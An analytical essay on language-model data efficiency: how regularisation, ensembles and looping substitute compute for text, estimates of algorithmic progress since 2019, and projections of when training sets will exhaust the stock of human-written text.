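Xu and colleagues showed that most of this advantage came from weak regularisation of the ordinary models. They trained diffusion and ordinary models with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88, much as the earlier papers had found. With stronger weight decay, the losses fell to 3.48 and 3.42. These are about equal for practical purposes, because the diffusion figure is only an upper bound on that model's loss. Results were similar at two other model sizes.

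Hiding tokens seems to help a little by itself. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models to predict the next token in both the original text and a copy with random tokens hidden. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model that already used strong weight decay, this lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. The model must process every passage twice, so each training step takes about twice as much computation.

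### Whether the gains hold at larger scale

Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. As the amount of text increased, the loss curves for standard training, strong regularisation and ensembles all fell at nearly the same rate, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24. If that continued, an ensemble would be about five times as data-efficient as standard training at any scale. But the largest corpus in these experiments was about 20,000 times smaller than DeepSeek's.

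Qin and colleagues were less hopeful about repetition. Their formula limits how much new text extra passes can replace, however many are made, and this limit, as a multiple of the original corpus, falls as models and corpora grow. At 20 tokens per parameter, unlimited repetition is worth about eight extra corpora of the same size for a model with 100 million parameters, and about four for a model with 600 million. Extending the formula to 1.6 trillion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gives only about a sixth of an extra corpus. This figure is very uncertain, because such a model is more than 2,000 times as large as any they trained.

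Researchers dispute part of this finding. Qin and colleagues found that repeated text loses value as the amount of text per parameter grows, while Chai and Xiong found that it gains value. Chai and Xiong attribute the disagreement to calculating that value from a fitted formula. Where the loss curve is nearly flat, a small error in the fit produces a large error in the estimated amount of text, as with the Slowrun ratios. Both groups agree that larger models can make less use of repetition when the corpus stays the same.

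Better regularisation may partly offset this. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, hiding tokens lowered the loss by 0.006 for their smallest model and by about 0.03 for their two largest, so the benefit grew with model size. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, found that earlier recipes can get worse with more compute because they keep weight decay the same for every model. The best weight decay in fact rises with both model size and the number of epochs. For U tokens of distinct text and R epochs, their scaling law has the form

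L = E + A/N^a + B/(UR)^b + overfitting penalty − ensemble gain

The overfitting penalty grows with the number of epochs and model size and shrinks as the corpus grows. The ensemble gain rises from zero for a single model towards a ceiling as the ensemble grows. On 100 million tokens, the earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10^19 operations. The new recipe reached 3.27 with the same compute and just under 3.20 with ten times as much.

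Vegesna and colleagues extrapolated this law to a corpus of 5 trillion tokens, more than 12,000 times the size of the largest corpus used to fit it, which had 400 million. For 10^29 operations, the law gives an ensemble with nearly two quadrillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as the Chinchilla rule would give and more than ten times the number of synapses in a human brain. Training it would take about 10,000 times the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The result is better read as a sign that the best size keeps growing with compute than as a plan for a real model.

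The best test at a larger scale involves looping alone. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (2026) compares two models of about 700 million parameters, each trained on 400 billion tokens, 4,000 times as many as Slowrun allows. One is an ordinary model, and the other sends each token through its layers twice. The looped model matched the ordinary model's final loss after only 233 billion tokens, a data-efficiency ratio of 1.7. Its full run took twice as much processor time, but it used only about 16 per cent more compute to reach the same loss, because it needed only 58 per cent of the text. This gain is much smaller than q0's, but it required far less extra compute.

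Some evidence suggests that looping holds up better than other parts of the recipe. Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues (2026) applied snapshots, looping and learning from earlier snapshots to models of molecules, DNA and crystals. *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* reports ratios of up to 56 for molecules and 24 for the other two, measured against existing methods in each field. Removing one part at a time from the molecule model showed that looping mattered more as the dataset grew, whereas learning from earlier snapshots helped most when data was scarcest. The recipe evidently works on more than English, but the high ratios depend partly on how well researchers in those fields had already tuned their methods for small datasets.

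### What a lower loss is worth

A lower loss is useful only if the model can do more, and the results here are encouraging, at least on simple tests. Qin and colleagues found that models with the same loss did about equally well on a range of benchmarks, whether they were trained on new, repeated or paraphrased text. Kim and colleagues' best ensemble beat their best model without strong regularisation by an average of 9 per cent on three tests of elementary science and everyday physical knowledge.

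On the same three tests, the largest version of q0 scored 49 per cent on ARC-Easy, 68 per cent on PIQA and 81 per cent on SciQ. Guessing would score about 25 per cent on ARC-Easy and SciQ and 50 per cent on PIQA. Mandal and colleagues convert the average score into an equivalent-data ratio of 16, even higher than the ratio for loss. But this ratio is less precise, because each score has a standard error of about one percentage point and the average scores of the reference models trained on 1.2 billion and 1.6 billion tokens differ by less than two points.

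Gains on individual benchmarks can also be misleading. Xu and colleagues report that hiding tokens raised their largest model's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, from 45 to 55 per cent. Guessing would score about 50 per cent, so neither version of the model had clearly learned to answer the questions. The same model improved by two points on SciQ and barely changed on several other tests. One BabyLM entry likewise lowered its loss without reliably doing better on tests of language.

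Even at a ratio of 12.9, q0 only matches a standard model trained on about a billion words, a third of what BERT trained on. Such a model is still far from a thirteen-year-old in general ability. The biggest open question is whether extra compute can let a model trained on so little text learn from examples in its prompt. In ordinary training, the circuits behind this ability appeared after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Counting repeats, q0 processed 96 billion tokens, but Mandal and colleagues tested it only on questions without examples, so it is unknown whether it had this ability.

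## Whether models have been learning more from each token over time

Slowrun shows that extra compute can replace some text. It is harder to tell whether ordinary training also needs less text than it used to, because nearly every published estimate of AI progress counts arithmetic operations instead of tokens. The closest thing to a direct experiment suggests that most of the gain in pretraining between 2019 and 2025 came from better text, and that training methods improved much less.

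### Compute, text and the quality of text

People use "algorithmic progress" for three things: reaching the same performance with less compute, reaching it with less text, and training on better text. Suppose a model with 10 billion parameters trains once on 200 billion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the training takes 1.2 × 10^22 operations. The table gives three invented ways to reach about the same performance as this model.

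| Method | Parameters used per token | Text collected (tokens) | Tokens processed | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 billion | 200 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| Network that uses half as many parameters | 5 billion | 200 billion | 200 billion | 0.6 × 10^22 |
| Two passes over half the text | 10 billion | 100 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| Training on only the best tenth of a larger collection | 10 billion | 1,000 billion | 100 billion | 0.6 × 10^22 |

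The smaller network halves the compute but needs just as many tokens, so it doesn't help a developer who is running out of text. Repeating the text halves the amount of text needed but doesn't reduce the compute. Selecting the best pages halves both the compute and the number of tokens processed, but the developer has to collect five times as much text first.

Some methods save compute by using more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of their extra compute on larger models. The Chinchilla paper corrected this in 2022, showing that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Developers who followed it got a lower loss for the same compute by training smaller models on more tokens. Most estimates of algorithmic progress include this correction, even though it increased the demand for text.

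### What the yearly estimates measure

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. They collected the losses and training compute of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula in which methods improve steadily with time. If a newer model had a lower loss than its compute would predict, they attributed the difference to better methods. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which means compute efficiency grew by a factor of 2.8 a year (1.8 to 5.3).

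Ho has since pointed out a serious weakness in the study, its assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower.

Later estimates measure other things. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of about sixfold a year using a scale that combines many benchmarks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold earlier that year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied the price of running a finished model. After adjusting for cheaper chips, and including only open models to reduce the effect of competition on prices, they found a gain of about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated how much less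 compute later models needed to match an earlier one.

| Estimate | What became cheaper | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining to a given loss | 2.8 times |
| Amodei, 2025 | Training to a given performance | About 4 times |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | Training to a given benchmark level | About 6 times |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running a model at a given benchmark score | About 3 times |
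| Ho, 2026 | All training to a given capability | About 10 times (2 to 50) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up with an earlier model, all training included | 16 to 60 times |

The last two estimates are the least certain. Ho calls his a best guess that might change from day to day. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of MIRI's post objected that its result depends mainly on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. According to the commenter, the developers of these models are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which makes the models easy to match with less compute.

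None of the six estimates measures data efficiency, and a large gain in compute efficiency can come with a large increase in training text. To illustrate how fast software improves, Ho compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model that scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after about the same amount of training compute. GPT-3 used all of its 175 billion parameters for each of its 300 billion training tokens. The newer model uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token, so if nearly all of its compute went into pretraining, it would have processed about 15 trillion tokens, about 50 times as many as GPT-3.

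The price of running a model is no better a guide to how much it learned from each token, because developers often lower that price by training a smaller model on more text.

### Gains that grow with scale

Much of the measured progress may come from a few old discoveries. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started with a small transformer and replaced one modern component at a time with an older equivalent, such as a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). Most components changed the compute needed to reach a given loss by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes since the LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, gave a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

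An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a transformer can refer directly to any earlier token in its input. Researchers trained both at a range of sizes, all under 30 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

The advantage grows because the two loss curves have different slopes. Suppose that, with C operations, the part of the loss that training can remove is K/C^p for an LSTM and M/C^q for a transformer. To match a transformer trained with C operations, the LSTM needs C' operations, where

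C'/C = (K/M)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

If p and q are equal, this ratio is the same at every scale. If q is larger, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the ratio rises as developers use more compute, even if nobody discovers anything new.

When the researchers extend their fit to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the transformer has a 352-fold advantage. The Chinchilla correction adds a factor of 3.7 and all the other changes together add a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because these gains multiply, the researchers measure each one's share on a logarithmic scale, where the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88 per cent of the total gain. The 22,000-fold gain they attribute to Ho's 2024 study is 6.5 times as large as their total. They think better data, better tokenizers or many smaller improvements might explain the difference.

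Whether efficiency appears to improve can depend on which model is used for comparison. A mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, uses only some of its parameters for each token. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this makes it about twice as compute-efficient as an ordinary transformer at any scale. If developers trained the same design with more compute each year, its efficiency would appear to grow by 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM but stay the same relative to an ordinary transformer.

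The figure of 352 is an extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude of compute, since the LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 operations. The researchers warn that it is sensitive to small errors in the slopes, so the direction of the result is more believable than the size. The experiments also compare compute, so they don't show how much less text a transformer needs than an LSTM, and the other large gain came from using more text.

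### How much came from the learning algorithm

Byrnes thinks that the learning algorithms behind language models have improved only modestly. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), he estimates that improvements other than the transformer and the Chinchilla correction have increased training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He attributes a factor of two or three to mixture-of-experts designs, a combined factor of less than 1.5 to five smaller changes, and perhaps another factor of two to tricks that Gundlach and colleagues left out.

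Byrnes puts other advances in separate categories. Some let models handle much longer inputs, and he doesn't know how to quantify these. Others make better use of particular chips, but these gains are limited because no program can use more than 100 per cent of a chip's capacity. Reinforcement learning, step-by-step reasoning and the ability to process images changed what models can do, so he doesn't count them as efficiency gains. The last category is better data.

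Byrnes checks this account against nanochat, whose standard models Slowrun uses as its baseline. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that four factors might multiply to give this reduction: 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from better use of the chips and 8 from better data. GPT-2's training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat trains on carefully chosen educational pages.

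Only the total of 600 was measured. Byrnes picked the four factors to be plausible and to multiply to that total, and he says he has no experience training language models. His factor of 5 for mixture-of-experts designs also isn't a gain in data efficiency. These designs save compute on each token, but they may need just as many tokens.

### The case for better data

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that forecasters credit algorithms with any progress that compute can't explain, although most of that progress comes from data. His main example is that Qwen3 performs far better than Llama 2 despite having nearly the same architecture and training setup. He attributes this to a larger training set that is also much closer to what people test, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He suspects that Llama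 2 would do better than Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody measures performance on them.

Millidge admits that he is arguing from experience rather than detailed evidence. Qwen3 also trained on 18 times as many tokens as Llama 2, so his example doesn't separate the effect of better text from the effect of more text, and improvement from more text isn't a gain in data efficiency.

Ho finds the argument fairly persuasive. In Epoch AI's newsletter he notes that a tenfold gain every year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as compute-efficient as GPT-2, although the two networks don't look different enough to explain that. Distillation might help explain the gain. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance with 3 per cent of the compute, but it learned from BERT, which first had to be trained in full. Ho isn't sure that such effects are large enough,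 because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress.

### Old recipes on new text

Millidge proposed settling the question by training an old recipe and a new one on both old and new data. A year later, Patel and Han (2026) ran a version of this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public corpus and one public training recipe (the network design, optimiser and settings). The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. They then trained small models on combinations of these recipes and corpora, with the same tokenizer throughout and up to 10^19 operations per run.

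Patel and Han compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss on a single test text would have favoured whichever corpus was most like it. At the largest budget, changing from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 one cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while changing from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one cut it by a factor of 3.7.

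The two gains overlap. Patel and Han report that making both changes together gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold.

These savings in compute can be roughly converted into savings in text. If two methods use the same number of tokens per parameter, a k-fold cut in compute shrinks both the model and the text by a factor of the square root of k. On that assumption, the 2025 recipe cut the text needed by a factor of about 1.9 compared with the 2019 recipe, and the 2025 corpus cut it by another factor of 3.5. So in six years, public training recipes may have roughly doubled what a small model learns from each token. The true figure could be quite different, since the best number of tokens per parameter may have changed.

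The experiment may understate what the recipes contributed. Patel and Han think many changes to the network helped mainly by keeping very large training runs from failing, which a small run can't show. The learning rate was the only setting they adjusted with much care. They also expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have room for plenty of mediocre text.

The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, a varied corpus that includes patents, code and parliamentary debates, did worse than the simpler 2019 corpus, perhaps because little of that material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The ranking might have been different on tests of programming or law.

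None of the runs was short of text, either. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 operations uses about 6 billion tokens, and even the 2019 corpus had about 9 billion. The runs were therefore unlikely to reveal whether a recipe was good at learning from scarce text.

### Why better text is a different kind of progress

Better training text reduces the amount a model needs, but it doesn't show that the model has become a better learner. If a model learns more chemistry from a page of a textbook than from a page of advertisements, replacing the advertisements with the textbook makes training more efficient, even though the model learns no more from either page than before. This matters for the comparison with children, who learn from ordinary, unfiltered family talk.

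Some ways of improving training data can also relieve a shortage of text. Better software can recover readable text from web pages that earlier tools garbled, specialists can write new material, and models can rewrite scarce text in useful new forms. Filtering helps a developer who has more text than compute, but it leaves less text to train on. Patel and Han note that most of their corpora are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and that selecting from a fixed collection can improve it only to a limited extent.

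### Kaplan's account of progress at Anthropic

Leading companies have much better data about their own progress, and in late 2026 two of them published some of it. On 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) released Anthropic's pretraining losses. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been fast enough in recent years to dominate the growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

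Kaplan and Millidge could both be right, though they seem to disagree, if Kaplan counts better data as algorithmic progress. He contrasts algorithmic progress only with the compute used to train a model, and the term often covers better data as well as better algorithms. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, for example, says people often use it for a category that includes data quality. If Kaplan means only better learning methods, his claim would be evidence that the methods used at Anthropic have improved much more than the public recipes in Patel and Han's experiment.

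Kaplan also says compute is still perhaps the most important resource, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A model may therefore seem to need little compute to train partly because other models have already used a lot of compute to write its training text.

The limit of 10^26 operations also barely constrains the amount of training text. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token could train on 167 trillion tokens within that limit, five times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. So Anthropic's models could have become far more compute-efficient while training on more text every year.

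A more capable model does not always have a lower pretraining loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index rose from 130 to 140.5. The improvement must have come mostly from later stages of training. The pretraining loss fell after 3.7 Sonnet, to 0.237 for Fable 5.2.

OpenAI's curve has changed more abruptly. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Every model was tested on the same text, which removes one problem with comparing losses.

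A faster fall could mean that the newer models learn more from each token, but it could equally come from larger models, more text or better text. The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so training on more or better code could lower the loss without any change in how the models learn. Outsiders would need to know how many tokens each model trained on and what those tokens contained to tell these explanations apart.

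### What a direct test would need

BabyLM and Slowrun compare methods on small, fixed amounts of text, so they don't show whether the recipes behind successive generations of large models have become more data-efficient.

Companies could probably measure the efficiency gain at constant compute by changing a calculation they already make. Davidson guesses that they measure progress by estimating how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's model. In a hypothetical example, a 2026 model takes 3 × 10^25 operations to train, and the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26, so efficiency has risen about 3.3-fold. Part of that gain may exist only at the larger scale, so Davidson suggests training a smaller model with the 2026 methods and the 2025 budget of 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match it, the gain at constant compute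 is 2.5-fold.

The same calculation with tokens in place of operations would give an equivalent-data ratio. Researchers would train models using recipes from, for example, 2019, 2022 and 2025 on random samples of one corpus, ranging from 1 billion to 100 billion tokens. If the 2019 recipe needed 60 billion tokens to reach the loss that the 2025 recipe reached with 20 billion, data efficiency would have tripled. Random sampling would keep the quality of the text the same, so better text could not explain the improvement.

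Researchers would also need to tune the recipes equally carefully, to avoid the weak baselines that inflated Slowrun's ratios. Each recipe should use its own best model size, number of passes and weight decay, without help from a model trained on other text. Researchers would have to measure loss per character, because the recipes use different tokenizers, and check that a lower loss led to better scores on tasks.

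Running the test twice would be useful, once with the same compute for every recipe and once with as much as each could use, since a method may need less text only because it uses more compute. A single pass over 100 billion tokens with a billion-parameter model takes about 6 × 10^20 operations. That is 60 times the largest amount of compute in Patel and Han's experiment, but less than a ten-thousandth of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro.

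## Whether efficiency gains can outrun the stock of human text

Developers want more text every year, but people add to the web slowly. If training sets keep doubling yearly, a single model will need all the usable public text by about mid-2029. Data efficiency would have to nearly double every year to postpone that date indefinitely. The best gains researchers have measured so far are one-off improvements that would delay it by about two years.

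### How Epoch AI estimated the stock

The data stock is the human-written text that is good enough and accessible enough to train on. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, working with Epoch AI, put it at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This is the standard estimate, and later articles by Silicon Canals and Data Stewards still use its figures.

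One estimate of the amount of text on the indexed web starts from the size of Google's search index, about 250 billion pages. With an average of about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, the central estimate is about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each number gave 510 trillion, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of this text is not worth training on. Villalobos and colleagues judged from filtering experiments that developers could use between 10 and 40 per cent of web text, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance. A fifth of the 510 trillion tokens leaves about 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text. The researchers then adjusted this figure to account for training on the same text several times. Earlier work suggested that repetition could be worth 3 to 15 times as much text, but they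 capped the multiplier at 5 because higher values would require a very wasteful number of passes. Multiplying by about three brings the stock to 300 trillion tokens.

As a check, they estimated how much people write. Internet users uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, and the total across all years is about 3,100 trillion. That total includes pages that search engines cannot index, so it is an upper limit.

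The estimate has changed a lot before. In 2022 the same group counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected developers to use it all by 2024. The figure rose fivefold when other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages could be better for training than books and papers, and it rose again when the group took into account that models can train on the same text more than once. Another change in filtering could change the estimate just as much.

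The accessible stock could also shrink, since the count includes pages whether or not their owners let AI companies copy them. If training sets double in size every year, each halving of the accessible text means developers will have used all of it a year sooner.

### How fast demand is growing

Kim and colleagues make the usual comparison between pretraining compute, which grows fourfold a year, and web text, which grows by 3 per cent a year. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the optimal amount of training text grows with the square root of compute, so fourfold growth in compute doubles the demand for text.

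Both parts of this calculation are uncertain. The original Chinchilla exponents imply that demand for text grows 2.1-fold a year, while those that Qin and colleagues fitted to newer models imply 1.7-fold. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. But according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training runs cannot outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely, and if they slow to that pace, demand for text will grow about 1.6-fold a year.

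Published training-set sizes have grown at a similar rate. DeepSeek's grew from 14.8 trillion tokens for V3 in December 2024 to 33 trillion for V4-Pro 16 months later, or about 1.8-fold a year. Growth across all developers looks slower. The largest total that any open-model developer had published was 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 and 36 trillion a year later. DeepSeek's 33 trillion in April 2026 was slightly lower, so growth over the two years was about 1.5-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues had projected 2.4-fold a year from the trend up to 2024, and Epoch AI gives 3.7-fold a year for language models since 2010.

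Companies that do not disclose their token counts may use much more. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion training tokens for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI did not disclose that number, which is close to the model's estimated compute divided by six times the 5.1 billion parameters it uses per token. It may therefore include repeated text and later stages of training. If all of it were distinct text, one model would already have used more than the 100 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues considered usable.

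Growth in training compute gives another estimate of when models could use up the stock of human text. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, relays a New York Times estimate that OpenAI needed nearly 10^27 operations to train GPT-6 Astra. If all of that went into pretraining at 20 tokens per parameter, the model trained on about 58 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that a model trained this way would use up the stock at about 5 × 10^28 operations, which they expected developers to reach in 2028. That is about 50 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. If training compute grows fourfold a year, closing that gap would take 2.8 years, which suggests 2029.

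### When demand reaches the stock

Full use means that one training run needs as much text as the whole stock. The time until then is

years = ln(S/D) / ln(g)

where S is the stock, D is the size of the largest training set today and g is its yearly growth. Starting with DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens in April 2026 and doubling every year, a stock of 300 trillion lasts 3.2 years. The table gives the dates for several growth rates. The last column gives the yearly improvement in data efficiency that would postpone full use for ever, which is g divided by the 1.03-fold growth of the web.

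| Yearly growth in training text | Basis | 100 trillion | 300 trillion | 1,000 trillion | Efficiency gain needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Sales of AI chips | Late 2028 | Early 2031 | Mid-2033 | 1.55-fold |
| 1.8-fold | DeepSeek, V3 to V4 | Early 2028 | Early 2030 | Early 2032 | 1.75-fold |
| 2-fold | Compute growing fourfold | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 | Early 2031 | 1.94-fold |
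| 2.4-fold | Trend up to 2024 | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 | Early 2030 | 2.33-fold |

The dates ignore the growth of the web, which would make the central date about three months later. The starting point affects them more than this growth does. If a company that publishes nothing already trains on 66 trillion tokens, the dates in the twofold row come a year earlier.

Villalobos and colleagues gave an 80 per cent chance that developers would reach full use of the stock of human text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. They estimated that full use would come in 2027 if developers trained smaller models on five times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends, and would have come in 2025 if they used 100 times as many. The largest published training sets are about a tenth of the stock, so no developer that discloses its totals has reached the extreme case.

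Progress would continue past these dates because developers could keep enlarging their models while training on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could match the gains from up to 100 times more compute spent in the usual way before leveling off. The estimate uses the same scaling law that gave an infinitely large model an equivalent-data ratio of about 8.5.

### How much time a gain in efficiency buys

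Models' efficiency at learning from text has improved by far less than twofold a year. The rough conversion from Patel and Han's experiment suggests that public training recipes cut the text needed by a factor of 1.9 in six years, an efficiency gain of about 11 per cent a year. If that continued while demand doubled yearly, the stock of human text would be fully used in early 2030 instead of mid-2029.

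A single large improvement could help more. If a new method made models k times as data-efficient in a single step, it would delay exhaustion of the stock by ln(k)/ln(g) years. The table is calculated for a gain that applies to the largest training runs, requires no extra compute and does not change how fast demand grows afterwards.

| One-off gain | Example | Years bought if demand doubles yearly | Years bought if demand grows 1.6-fold |
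|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Looping, tested on 400 billion tokens | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 3.75-fold | Kim and colleagues' largest ensemble | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 5-fold | Their estimate for infinite ensembles | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 10-fold | Slowrun in March 2026 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| 100,000-fold | Closing most of the gap with people | 16.6 | 24.5 |

If developers kept doubling their training sets, even a model that learned language from as little text as a person does would delay the exhaustion of human text by less than two decades. Closing the full 250,000-fold gap adds only 1.3 years to the figure in the last row. But developers would then have little reason to keep doubling, because such a model could learn most of what it needed from a small fraction of the web.

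### Counting repetition twice

The tenfold row overstates what Slowrun would add to the stock, because the 300 trillion tokens and the Slowrun ratios both already count the gain from training on the same text several times. The ratio of 12.9 that Mandal and colleagues reached includes a factor of about 4 from a weak baseline and four ordinary epochs. Only the remaining factor of a little over three extends the stock, and it adds about 1.7 years instead of the 3.7 that the full ratio would add.

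Kim and colleagues tuned the number of epochs in their baseline, so their ratios need no such correction. The largest ensemble they trained would delay the exhaustion of human text by 1.9 years, close to the corrected Slowrun figure. Part of this gain comes from larger models. Villalobos and colleagues already allow a hundredfold extra compute for training bigger models on a fixed amount of text, so adding the two would count model size twice.

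### What the extra compute costs

These methods save text by using more compute, which developers also want for larger models. The best q0 run processed 75 times as many tokens as the standard model it matched, and looping increased the compute used per token. If compute grows fourfold a year, it takes 3.1 years to grow 75-fold. A developer who relied on this method because text had run out would therefore reach each level of performance at least three years later than one who had enough new text. The method would still be worth using if the alternative were no progress, but it would not keep progress at its present pace.

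Looping alone needs much less extra compute. Its 1.7-fold saving in text would offset nine months of doubling in text use and took only about 16 per cent more compute, so it would cause almost no delay.

It is unclear whether the larger gains would carry over to trillions of tokens. Kim and colleagues expect their gains to hold, but under the law that Qin and colleagues fitted, repetition loses most of its value in very large models. Researchers at Magic, a coding-model company, report in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that many changes that improve tiny models do nothing for big ones. They now test every change on three models spanning a hundredfold range of compute, and keep it only if the trend suggests it will help at full scale. Nobody has published a test like this for ensembles or hundreds of epochs on anything near a trillion tokens.

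### If training shifts to reinforcement learning

The forecast assumes that pretraining keeps its share of compute. Reinforcement learning needs problems and a way to check the answers, but very little human-written text. If developers shift compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, the demand for text will grow more slowly.

Shifting compute away from pretraining reduces demand for text less than proportionally, because demand depends on the square root of pretraining compute. If a developer cuts pretraining from 80 per cent of its training compute to 20 per cent over four years, pretraining ends up with a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have had and needs half the text. This delays full use of the stock by one year, and once the shift is over, demand goes back to doubling every year. To hold demand steady, the developer would have to stop increasing pretraining compute.

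Some developers may shift compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Magic describes its pretraining work as quite mature and says it will now scale up reinforcement learning on long tasks. Its largest model scored above 90 per cent on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, after reinforcement learning that used only about 0.2 per cent as much compute as pretraining. A model's abilities can therefore improve substantially without new text. But reinforcement learning only works if the model already succeeds sometimes, and for most skills that depends on pretraining. Leading companies don't publish how they divide their compute, so outsiders can't tell how far the shift has gone.

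### Specialist text will run short first

Developers want training sets with a higher share of mathematics, code and scientific writing than the web has, so they will use up those kinds of text sooner. Suppose that medical writing makes up 1 per cent of the stock and a developer wants it to be 5 per cent of the training set. If demand doubles every year, the medical text will run out 2.3 years before the rest, in early 2027 instead of mid-2029.

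The same problem arises in languages other than English. In *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, Stan (2026) reports that only 1.3 per cent of web content is in Chinese. That share of 300 trillion tokens is about 4 trillion, an eighth of DeepSeek's training set. The Chinese government now treats data as strategic infrastructure and plans to build national datasets by 2028. The web figure probably leaves out much of what people in China write inside apps. Chinese developers can also train on English text, so the shortage is more likely to affect a model's knowledge of China than its general ability.

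Plentiful text can partly make up for scarce text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) develops formulas for training sets in which one data source is unlimited and the others are scarce, and cites evidence that good text in one language can replace some of the text missing in another. Substitution is more promising for learning grammar and reasoning than for learning facts that only the scarce text contains.

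### Where more text could come from

AI companies are already buying text that is not online. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese article from July 2026, describes them buying used books in orders of 1,000 to a million copies, which raised booksellers' sales fivefold within months. At 100,000 words each, a million different books come to about 130 billion tokens, or 0.4 per cent of DeepSeek's training set. Since this adds so little text, the buyers must want the books for their quality or their subjects.

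Private text is far more plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and messaging apps such as WhatsApp each hold about 1,000 trillion tokens. Training on all of it would delay running out of text by only about a year and a half, and would seriously breach users' privacy. Much of the writing is also probably poor training material, and rival companies control different parts of it.

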